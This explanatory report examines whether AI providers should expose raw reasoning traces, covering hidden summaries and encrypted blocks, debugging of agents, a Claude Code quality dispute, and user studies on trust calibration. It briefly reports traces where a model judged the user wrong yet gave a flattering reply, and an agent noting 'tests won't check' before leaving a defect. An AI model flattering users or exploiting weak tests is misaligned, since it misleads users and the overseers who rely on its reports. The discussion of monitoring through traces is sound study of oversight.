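# Should users, developers and researchers be able to see the raw reasoning of AI models?

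## What is a raw reasoning trace, and what do users see instead?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before it answers. That text, exactly as the model generated it, is the raw reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. It can run from a line or two to many pages, and it may contain arithmetic, false starts, guesses about what the user meant and plans for the next step. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Companies now sell such models for programming, mathematics and research, and for agents, which are systems that use tools such as web search to carry out a task over many steps.

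Each company decides whether outsiders can read the trace. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI withhold the raw text and offer a summary, an encrypted copy or nothing. DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies send readable reasoning along with the answer. The choice affects ordinary users, developers (the people and firms that build software on a model) and researchers who study how models behave.

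### How a model produces a trace, and who pays for it

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each new token depends on the user's request and everything the model has already written. A reasoning model works the same way but is trained differently. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, describes using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result, to make the text the model writes before its answer more useful. During training, o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and drop an approach that was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

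The model writes the trace first, then a marker that closes the trace, then the answer. *Reasoning Parser*, part of the documentation for LightLLM, a program for running models on one's own servers, shows this layout for DeepSeek's R1. A parser splits the output at the closing marker and puts the trace and the answer in separate fields. The trace is ordinary text, generated in the same stream as the answer, and it is part of the model's input for every word of the answer. A company that hides the trace has it in readable form and chooses not to send it.

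Companies charge for tokens in the trace as well as the answer, because both take computation to produce. OpenAI says in its current developer guide that a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 for the trace and answer together. A developer who sets the limit too low can reach it while the model is still reasoning, and then pays for a trace they cannot see and gets no answer. One sample response in Google's *Gemini thinking* has 297 tokens of thought and 171 tokens of answer, so nearly two thirds of the billed output would be text that the customer sees only in summary. On the day o1 appeared, the software developer Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called being billed for hidden tokens a frustrating detail.

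### Four things a provider can return

In an invented example, a customer in London writes to a travel company's booking assistant, "Move my trip to 03/04/2027 and tell me the change fee." She means 3 April, a Saturday, when the fee is £65. The model reads the date in the American order, as 4 March, a Thursday, when the fee is £40. The assistant replies that it has moved the trip and that the fee is £40. The reply contains no date, so nothing in it looks wrong.

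If the provider returns the raw trace, the developer who runs the assistant can find a line such as "03/04/2027, so March 4, that's a Thursday, weekday fee, £40", which shows both the mistake and its consequence. DeepSeek returns the raw trace. *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode"), the company's current guide in Chinese, describes a field for the chain of thought beside the field for the answer. In one of the guide's examples, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model calls a tool that gives the current date, writes "Today is 2026-04-19, so tomorrow is 2026-04-20", and only then requests the forecast. If the model had calculated the date incorrectly, a reader could have found the error in the trace.

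A reasoning summary is a shorter rewriting of the trace, made for display. For the London booking, it might read "Checked the new travel date against the fee table and worked out the charge", which is accurate but unhelpful, or it might keep the words "4 March". The developer can't control which details it includes. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, a different model from the one the customer selected writes the summary, and the model that does the reasoning never receives it. A Google employee described a similar arrangement in the developer forum thread *Massive Regression*, calling the summary "purely cosmetic" because the system produces it afterwards and the model still reasons with its full thoughts. Omissions from the summary therefore don't affect the answer, and a customer who has only the summary can't check it against the trace.

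Summaries vary a lot in how much of the reasoning they keep. In SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* (SpaceXSI is the name xAI's documentation now uses for the company), the example summary for a physics problem keeps the equations line by line. In OpenAI's example, a question about the capital of France gets a six-word answer, and the four-sentence summary is mostly about the reply's length and tone.

The encrypted reasoning block lets a provider hide the trace from the customer and still return it to the model with the next request. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the developer's software or the provider's servers must supply the conversation so far each time. Many tasks take several requests, for instance when the model asks for a fee table, waits for it and then continues. If the trace were lost between requests, the model would lose its plan. The provider therefore encrypts the trace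 with a key that only it holds and sends the result to the customer as a long string of characters. The customer's software stores the string and returns it unchanged with the next request, and the provider's servers decrypt it and give the trace back to the model.

In the London case, the developer's string would still contain the error about the date, but the developer could not see it. If the customer next asked for a hotel, the assistant might well book one for March.

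Anthropic calls its version a signature and describes it as "an encrypted copy of the full reasoning". Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* uses a looser phrase, "encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process", which doesn't specify exactly what they contain. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the developer McCanna describes searching the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text.

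Providers also restrict where customers can reuse these blocks. OpenAI discards them when a customer switches to another model family, moves to a less capable model or changes organisation partway through a conversation. The company lists this among its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. On Anthropic's newest models, a developer who edits an earlier part of the conversation may get an error when sending the later blocks back. DeepSeek also carries reasoning from one request to the next, but as plain text. Once a request involves tools, the developer must send the earlier traces back, and the system rejects later requests that lack them.

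Finally, a provider can return no readable reasoning at all. The developer of the booking assistant would then see only the £40 reply and a token count, say 180, indicating that the model had done some reasoning. OpenAI and Google both do this unless the customer asks for a summary. Anthropic does it by default on its newer models, which return an empty reasoning field alongside the encrypted copy. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to appear sooner; the price stays the same. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may not work. Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse such a request, and it has a separate refusal category for this, "reasoning_extraction".

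### Provider practice from o1 to late 2026

When OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed a model-written summary, citing competitive advantage and the monitoring of models among its reasons. DeepSeek showed R1's raw trace in January 2025. In documentation for its reasoning model, it offered customers the chain of thought to "view, display, and distill". Anthropic moved from showing full traces to showing summaries. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, written for people who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. Google removed raw thoughts from its programming interface, then in May 2025 replaced them with summaries in AI Studio, its browser workbench for developers. Many developers protested the AI Studio change.

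By late 2026, the American companies in the table below withheld the raw trace and the Chinese ones returned readable reasoning. The Chinese companies' assurances differ in strength. DeepSeek states that it returns the chain of thought. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, describes a field containing the model's reasoning but says that for its current models this text "may be returned". Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* promises "the thinking process" of the company's Qwen models. Neither Moonshot's wording nor Alibaba's guarantees that the text is unedited.

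| Provider and models | What the customer receives besides the answer | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Nothing readable by default; a summary on request; an encrypted block when OpenAI does not store the conversation | 22 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models | Nothing readable by default; a summary on request; an encrypted copy of the trace | 25 November 2026 |
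| Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash and earlier | Nothing readable by default; a summary on request; an encrypted signature | 24 June 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceXSI): Grok 4.7 | A summary; an encrypted block | 23 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek: DeepSeek Flash and V4 Pro | The raw trace | 28 November 2026 |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3.1 Pro and K3 | Reasoning text, with the caveat "may be returned" | 15 November 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud: Qwen3 models | Reasoning text when thinking is on | 31 December 2025 |

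The rows for Google and Alibaba rely on older documentation than the other rows, but later evidence supports them. In August 2026 Google Cloud still required thought signatures for its models, by then including Gemini 3.7 Flash. In May 2026 Alibaba Cloud's Chinese documentation described the same readable field for a range of models, including Qwen3.6 Max. The documentation for Strands Agents, a developer toolkit, confirms that current Grok models return only the summary and never the full chain of thought.

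### The terms of the dispute

Distillation means training one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, produced. Raw traces let developers train the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, which is why companies that fear copying care about raw traces.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. In the London example, the trace is unfaithful if the model did not get the £40 from the March reading and the trace is only a plausible story. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the trace can predict or detect the model's behaviour, such as an attempt to deceive a user. A trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful, because it may leave out part of what drove an answer and still give a reader enough warning of what the model is about to do. OpenAI assumed that o1's hidden trace was "faithful and legible"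 when it made the case for monitoring the model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, and run the model themselves. Whoever runs it receives every token it generates, including the trace. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, for instance, gives instructions for running that model on one's own server. A closed model is available only through its company's app or programming interface, but its trace may still be visible. The July 2026 article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba has kept the weights of its top Qwen models closed since late 2025. Alibaba's customers can still read the reasoning of models such as Qwen3.6 Max.

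Those who want access argue that developers need raw traces to find errors and that outside researchers need them to study safety. They also argue that users could better judge which answers to trust, and that people affected by a model's output have a claim to know how it was produced. Those who favour withholding the traces reply that they can contain harmful or private material and that competitors could use them to copy the model. They add that displaying traces would push companies to train models to make them presentable, which would make the traces unreliable for monitoring. Open-weight models are relevant to all of these replies, because anyone can already read the raw traces of some capable models.

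## Do developers need raw traces to debug prompts and agents?

Developers objected to hidden reasoning from the day OpenAI released o1. Willison wrote that day that for someone who builds on language models, "interpretability and transparency are everything to me". He called it a big step backwards to run a complex prompt and not see key details of how the model had handled it. Because o1 was new, he could only predict what he would miss. When Google removed its traces eight months later, developers were already using them and could describe what they had lost.

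### What developers used Gemini's traces for

Until May 2025, anyone testing a prompt in AI Studio could read Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw trace along with its answer. Google had kept the traces there for developers, but replaced them with summaries at its I/O conference that month. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, one user described every summary as a variation on "I am completing this task".

Most of the uses developers described involved catching a misunderstanding early. The same user had often found, while reading a trace, that the model had subtly misread a requirement or had failed to process a document. In the second case, the final answer was written as if the model had read the document. Another user said the trace often revealed that they had left something out of the prompt and that the model had filled the gap with a wrong assumption, which the answer didn't mention. The user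 could then fix the prompt by adding a sentence.

Others used traces to tune system instructions, which a developer writes once and the model receives in every conversation. One user needed the model to follow such instructions rigorously and read the trace each time to check that it had. A developer who built agents said traces had "helped enormously" in tuning their workflows, but accepted that showing them carried some danger. Elsewhere in the thread, an experienced user said traces helped in managing long conversations by showing which reasoning was still useful for the task and which failed attempts the user could delete before the next request.

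Some people also found the trace more candid than the answer. They described traces in which the model noted that the user was wrong but then chose a polite, encouraging reply. A developer who saw only the reply would carry on with a bad idea.

Google's first response announced the summaries and asked people why they wanted raw thoughts. A later staff reply conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed, "especially for debugging prompts and validating Gemini's assumptions". Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, defended summaries in the consumer Gemini app, where he said very few people read the thoughts. He accepted that raw thoughts had clear value for developers and said that returning them to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He could also easily imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems", because models would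 do more of their work during reasoning and developers would need to follow it. A product manager for the API then promised early notice of future changes and asked for help setting the right level of detail in the summaries, but did not promise raw traces. Google does not appear to have restored them, as its developer documentation from June 2026 still offers only summaries.

The thread includes only people who were annoyed enough to post, and none of them measured how much time traces had saved. Google's concession is stronger evidence than the number of complaints, because the company had reason to defend its summaries and still agreed that they were inadequate for debugging.

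### When answers get worse and nobody can see why

Several users believed that the new display had also made Gemini's answers worse. Kilpatrick denied this, calling the summaries "purely cosmetic", but in the same post he acknowledged many reports that the 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on certain tasks. The answers may well have become worse for a reason other than the display.

If raw traces had still been available, a developer who had saved an old one could have rerun the prompt, compared the two traces, and seen whether the model now reasoned for less time or went wrong at a different step. With summaries, the developer could see only that the answer had changed. One user noticed that each summary appeared after a delay and inferred that the model was writing the full text first. This was correct, but the user had to rely on Google to confirm it.

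A larger dispute of this kind broke out in spring 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Heavy users said it had become careless. Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a long complaint on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* noted that Claude had written the attached report. The figures come from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), for which the developer benvanik had Claude analyse 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April.

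Every reasoning block in those files was readable until 4 March. Anthropic began hiding the text on 5 March and was hiding all of it by 12 March. The report estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of the encrypted signature, which had closely tracked that of the readable text (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after Anthropic hid the text.

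The record of the agent's actions supported the same conclusion. The agent read 6.6 files per edit at first, but 2.0 by mid-March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The report concluded that hiding the reasoning "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality.

Anthropic answered on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* denied that the company ever degrades its models intentionally and traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

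| Change | In effect (2026) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort, which governs how much the model reasons, lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent forgot why it had made its edits and repeated itself |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

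The first change came one day before Anthropic began hiding the reasoning, so a customer could hardly have told the two apart. How openly Anthropic had announced the first change was also disputed. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had lowered the effort level "quietly", but a spokesperson pointed to the published list of updates, and Anthropic later said that a notice in the product had explained it.

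Neither side's account explains everything. The logs are good evidence that the agent behaved differently for this customer, but weak evidence of why. Most of the estimated fall in reasoning happened in February, before the text disappeared and before any of Anthropic's three changes. Anthropic had brought a new model, Opus 4.6, to Claude Code that month, which might explain part of the fall. The customer also changed how they worked, running at most three sessions at once in February but five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The early baseline is also small. The report's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one.

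Readable traces might not have settled the matter either. They were fully visible throughout February, when the steepest fall occurred, and the detailed analysis came only afterwards. A count of reasoning tokens would have been enough to show how much the model was reasoning, and one of the report's requests was for that count, even if the text stayed hidden.

Anthropic's engineers had trouble as well. They missed the deletion bug in testing and took more than a week to find its cause, because a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post named after Anthropic's, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". The faults were in the software around the models rather than in the models themselves.

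### One failure in three records

When an agent fails, its developer may have up to three records of the run: a log of its actions, a summary of its reasoning and the raw trace. In simple cases the log is enough. The travel assistant that misread 03/04/2027 had to call the booking system to move the trip, so the developer's own log of that call would contain the date 2027-03-04. The developer could find the mistake by comparing that date with the customer's message.

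Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, describe a real failure that is much harder to find this way. They asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working as a programming agent, to change the code of NodeBB, a program for running online forums, so that certain tags, such as "locked", were reserved for privileged users. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, but the agent's new check compared tags exactly as people typed them. An ordinary user could therefore enter LOCKED, pass the check and create the reserved tag.

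The action log of such a run lists the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the edits it made. The log includes the faulty comparison, but it looks reasonable on its own. It is wrong only because code elsewhere changes capitals to lower case, so a reviewer would have to know about that code or go looking for it. The agent's patch failed the benchmark's tests, but none of them tried this trick, so the failures would lead the developer to other defects.

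A summary might read "Added a permission check for reserved tags and reviewed how the forum handles them" (an invented example, since the researchers worked with the raw text). Like the summary of the London booking, it would be accurate but useless for finding the bug.

The raw trace for step 28 contains the line "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." The agent raised the right question but guessed the answer. This line shows the developer where to look in the code and how to prevent a repeat, for instance by stating the rule in the task or instructing the agent to check the existing code before deciding such questions.

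Finding the line takes work because an average run in the study had 70 steps and nearly 25,000 tokens of reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest searching for telltale phrases, such as a hedge that the agent never follows up, or "tests won't check". The same model wrote that second phrase in a different task before leaving a defect in its code. The patch passed the tests, so the only hint of the defect was in the trace.

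The study also roughly indicates how often traces help. It covered 400 runs by four open-weight models on 100 programming tasks, and 188 of the runs failed. The researchers linked 127 of those failures, about two thirds, to at least one false statement in the trace about the code, the task or the proposed fix. They then replayed each run to the point just before the agent submitted its work, corrected one false statement and asked for a revision. In 89% of these replays, the agent repaired the defect linked to the statement. The agent completed the task after only 11.5% of the corrections, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the repaired behaviour.

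Unlike a developer at work, the researchers first built a corrected version of each patch, so they knew what was wrong before they searched the trace for its origin. They also treated the replays as proof that the false statements caused the defects, which slightly overstates the evidence. An agent that receives the correct fact might repair its code even if the false sentence had played no part in the original mistake. The replays do show that the researchers could use the trace to find corrections that worked. All four models were open-weight, and a customer who gets only summaries could not repeat the exercise.

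### Debugging without the trace

A developer without traces can still experiment. They could send the travel assistant the request 20 times as the customer wrote it and 20 times with the date written as "3 April 2027", using a test copy of the booking system so that no real bookings change. If the fee is usually £40 in the first set and £65 in the second, the date format is the cause. This is better evidence than a line in a trace, because it shows that changing the date format changes the fee.

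Anthropic found its third fault this way. Its engineers removed lines from Claude Code's system instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations than before and found that the instruction to be brief had caused a 3% drop in one evaluation. The method's weakness is that someone must first suspect the right cause. The travel assistant's developer could spend a day varying the fee table, the customer's details and the wording of the request before thinking of the date. A line containing "March 4" in the trace would immediately suggest varying the date.

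Software can also search the logs. *CodeTracer* (2026) describes a tool that reorganises a coding agent's logs into a structured history and looks for the step where the run began to fail. The tool did substantially better than a language model given the raw logs, but its best result was 48% on a score that penalises both missed steps and false alarms. Even imperfect diagnoses can evidently help an agent recover, since runs that had originally failed recovered without a larger budget when the agents were given the diagnoses and run again.

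Logs record an action only after the agent has taken it, which is a disadvantage when timing matters. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that reasoning, though not completely reliable, is often the first sign that an agent is going astray, and that seeing it can let someone stop the agent before it does something destructive. He offers no measurements to support this. For known risks, a simpler safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. If the travel assistant had to ask "Move your trip to Thursday 4 March for £40?", the customer would catch the error. This works for actions a developer can list in advance, but it would not have prevented the mistake with the forum tags, which was a small decision in the middle of a long task.

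### How far a misleading trace matters

The strongest doubts are about whether traces explain what a model did. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat during the Gemini dispute that most users can't make sense of the text these models produce. He said DeepSeek's R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. A paper he co-wrote argues that a trace can look like a person's working without serving the same purpose. In several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct results solved problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces. If the content of a trace can matter so little, a developer who reads it as an explanation may be misled.

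For debugging, this objection is weaker than it seems, because a developer can treat the trace as a lead and test it. Suppose the travel assistant's trace contains "March 4" but the fee stays at £40 when the customer writes the date out in full. The lead was false, and checking it used up a few test runs. The greater risk is that a developer takes the trace as proof and rewrites a prompt based on it alone.

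However, false leads are common. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 97% of the successful runs also contained at least one false statement. In the failed runs, only about one false statement in 26 was directly linked to a defect. The agent often corrected itself later or never relied on the mistaken belief, so a developer who stops at the first error in a trace will usually have found a harmless one.

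A trace that omits the fault can be more misleading, because it gives the developer nothing to test. The researchers found no false statement directly linked to the defect in 61 of the 188 failures. In one of these, the agent wrote out a new file by hand and declared that it had 77 lines when it had 81, so the end of the file was lost and the program would not build. The action log showed the error but the reasoning did not, so a developer who trusted the reasoning would have looked in the wrong place.

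### What user studies have measured

Three recent studies of how people diagnose programming agents' failures compared ways of presenting a run. *AgentStepper* (2026) had 12 students and doctoral candidates interpret agents' runs and look for bugs using an interactive debugger. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) showed 20 people recorded runs, either in the plain display of the tool OpenCode or in a visual layout, and reported that the layout helped them locate errors more effectively and efficiently. In the human evaluation in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), structured explanations of a failure did better than both the raw record of the run and a general-purpose model's explanation.

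These results suggest that a summary written for debugging might help many developers more than pages of raw reasoning. A tool that writes such a summary still needs the full trace, which only the model company can currently provide for a closed model.

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether developers explain failures faster and more accurately when they have the raw trace as well as logs and summaries. The evidence that raw traces help developers debug is therefore mainly testimony from people who used them, with some support from Google's concession and from the failures that Wang and colleagues diagnosed afterward.

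## Do visible traces help people judge when to trust an answer?

Developers read traces to find out why something went wrong, but most users only need to decide whether to act on the answer. The customer in London who moved her trip knows when she wants to travel, so if the assistant showed its trace, she would see "March 4" and know that it had misunderstood her. But a student who asks for the value of a difficult integral can read every line of the trace and still not know whether the answer is right.

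Researchers have run controlled experiments on this question, which they do not appear to have done for debugging. Most of the experiments are small, and some used explanations a model wrote on request instead of raw traces. But they measure people's decisions as well as their stated preferences.

### More trust and better trust

Trust calibration means accepting a model's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. If a model gets five out of ten questions right, a user who accepts every answer makes five mistakes, and so does a user who rejects every answer. A visible trace that persuaded the second user to accept every answer would greatly increase trust without changing the number of mistakes.

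Explanations often make people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it is right, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Bansal and colleagues found this effect, and Kim and colleagues found it for explanations by language models, although people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies. Raw traces have plenty of inconsistencies. A trace may contain one answer, doubts about it and then a different answer, and a summary can leave these out. Readers might therefore get a warning from raw traces that they wouldn't get from polished explanations.

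### An experiment with R1's traces

Palod and colleagues tested whether visible traces help people judge when to trust an answer. They wanted people who could follow an argument but could not check the answer themselves, so they recruited high school graduates online and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek's R1 had answered four of them correctly, and participants had to judge which ones. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

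The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the question and R1's answer. Another also read R1's raw trace. A third read a summary of the trace, up to 250 words long, written by GPT-4o-mini. The last two groups read text that another DeepSeek model, V3, wrote about R1's answer after the fact. One read an explanation of why the answer was correct, even when it was not. The other read reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

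These texts differ greatly for one problem, an integral that R1 solved correctly. In the raw trace, R1 derives a shortcut, derives it again to check that it is always valid, and then works through the integration line by line. The summary gives the shortcut but replaces the integration with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find", followed by the result, so a reader can't check the calculation. The reasons for doubting the answer mostly describe generic mistakes that R1 could have made, such as a sign error that would have led to another of the listed options.

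The researchers' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the question | All answers: share accepted | Right answers: share accepted (recall) | Wrong answers: share accepted | Correct judgments (accuracy) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
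| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Half of the answers were right, so the overall acceptance rate is the average of the rates for right and wrong answers. The rate for wrong answers is therefore twice the overall rate minus the rate for right answers. For the raw trace, that is 2 × 64.5 − 75.0 = 54.0, which matches the figure in the paper. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates for right answers (recall), 76.0% with the trace and 60.9% with the answer alone. Those values would put the acceptance of wrong answers at 53.0% and 53.7%, so the comparison hardly changes.

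False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept as many wrong answers as before. At the rates in the table, someone judging 100 right and 100 wrong answers would accept 60 right and 54 wrong ones if they saw only the answers, so false trust would be 47%. With the raw trace, they would still accept 54 wrong answers, but false trust would fall to 42% because they would accept 75 right ones.

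### Did the traces only persuade?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures fit that description for the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. The figures for the raw trace fit it poorly, because people who saw the trace did not accept more wrong answers.

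Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones shows how well people told them apart. The gap would be zero for someone who could not. It was about 6 points with the answer alone, 15 with the summary, 16 with the one-sided explanation, and 21 with either the raw trace or the arguments for and against. On these figures, trace readers could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as any other group in the study, but they were more inclined to accept an answer of either kind than people who had read both sides.

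Some of the paper's claims don't match its results. The introduction says that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was lower with the trace. The paper also says that only the people shown arguments for and against both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people shown the answer alone. The summary group did both as well, by smaller margins.

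The worry is still justified in one important respect, because reading a trace did not protect people from wrong answers. People who read one accepted more than half of the wrong answers, just as they would have done without it.

These comparisons are all uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The published tests compare each display only with the arguments for and against, not the trace with the answer alone or the summary. Two of the results for judgment were statistically significant. Compared with people who read both sides, people who saw only the answer judged less accurately, and people who read the one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers. Trace readers also accepted more wrong answers, but that difference could easily be chance.

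The experiment leaves a wide range of possible effects. A rough calculation from the published percentages, treating every judgment as independent, suggests that the trace could plausibly have changed acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a 14-point decrease to a 14-point increase. It could have raised acceptance of right answers by between 2 and 28 points. The true ranges are wider because each person made eight judgments. The choice of problems adds more uncertainty, since four of them were shown to every participant. Two of those four had wrong answers, and they supplied half of all the judgments on wrong answers. The paper pools the results for all the problems, so readers can't tell whether one especially convincing trace had a large effect.

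The results also depend on the even split between right and wrong answers. The researchers chose it because people who accept everything do well when a model is rarely wrong, which would hide the differences between displays. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, trace readers would judge correctly 72% of the time, people who read both sides 66%, and people who saw only the answer 59%. Someone who accepted everything would be correct 90% of the time. In practice, acceptance rates might change with a more reliable model, but if they didn't, a display that encourages acceptance could help people judge correctly more often. When a wrong answer is much more harmful than an unnecessary second check, as with a drug dose, it matters most how often people accept wrong answers, and the trace made no difference to that.

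### The feeling of having understood

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes least often for the raw trace (56.5% of the time) and most often for the one-sided explanation (83.0%). The trace was the only one of these texts that R1 wrote while working on the problem. V3, which had no part in producing the answer, wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards.

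This feeling strongly influenced what people accepted. Readers accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they said the trace had helped, and 35.6% of the time when they said it had not. But the feeling was only a weak guide to whether the answer was right. The paper's percentages imply that 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the answers with unhelpful ones.

Readers are poorly placed to judge whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones.

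### Readers who can check and readers who cannot

Before they saw R1's answer, the participants in the exam experiment said whether they knew the solution. Their accuracy differed a great deal between the groups:

| Could they solve the problem? | Answer alone | Raw trace | Summary | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
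| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation or with a summary, presumably because they could compare R1's answer with their own. They did much worse with the raw trace, perhaps because reading a page of plausible reasoning led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. The difference could also be due to chance, since the paper gives no counts for these subgroups and few participants can have known many of the answers.

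Everyone else did slightly worse than chance when they saw only the answer. With the raw trace, accuracy rose by 14 points for people who might have solved the problem and by 12 points for people who could not. For that second group, the raw trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust of any display, though only by a point or two. This fits poorly with the paper's advice that people who doubt their ability benefit most from reading both sides.

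A trace can help someone who couldn't solve the problem, because checking is often easier than solving. A reader who would never have found the shortcut for an integral might still catch an arithmetic slip, or notice that the model kept changing its answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier research for the claims that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people bother to verify only when it takes little effort. A long raw trace may contain what readers need to verify an answer but take too much effort to check.

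People don't need the trace when a problem is easy. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to judge R1's answers to three problems, with its reasoning displayed in different ways. People judged the answer correctly in 17 of 18 trials with the raw text, and in 17 and 16 with two visual layouts. One problem was to work out how many hair clips a girl sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Most adults can do that sum in their heads, so the experiment could not have shown that any display improved their judgment.

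Both experiments used set problems, so they didn't test what may be the best use of a trace, which is checking whether the model misunderstood the request. The London customer can't inspect the fee table or the booking system, but she knows her own travel date, and the model got it wrong. Many of the developers who complained to Google had read traces to catch such misunderstandings. A participant given an exam question has no private knowledge of what it was supposed to mean. An experiment in which people brought their own requests might find a larger benefit from traces, at least for catching misunderstandings.

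### Errors that readers find and errors they miss

Lim and colleagues studied whether people could find a mistake in written reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reading in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller questions. The study used only the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote in its answers on request, which averaged about four steps, and not its hidden trace. The researchers kept the problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format and planted a single error in some of the texts, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. Fifty people, recruited in university classes, looked for the errors.

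Plain step-by-step reasoning worked best. Readers located 95.5% of the planted errors in it and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound texts. When GPT-5 had written a plan first, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound texts. People's preferences were a poor guide to which formats helped them. More people preferred the plan-first format (26%) than the plain steps (22%). Participants most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for evaluating an answer critically, though it had the highest false-alarm rate, 20.8%.

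These percentages come from small samples. Each person judged one text in each format in this task, so each format received at most 50 judgments, split between sound and faulty texts. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with just two mistakes and five. The difference in the share of errors found, 95.5% versus 57.1%, is harder to explain by chance, although the paper's main text reports no significance tests.

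The result supports showing people the steps, but it doesn't show that they would do as well with a raw trace. Four tidy steps are much more like a good summary, such as the example in xAI's documentation that keeps the equations line by line, than like pages of R1 output full of doubts and repetition. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, which ordinary users may not be.

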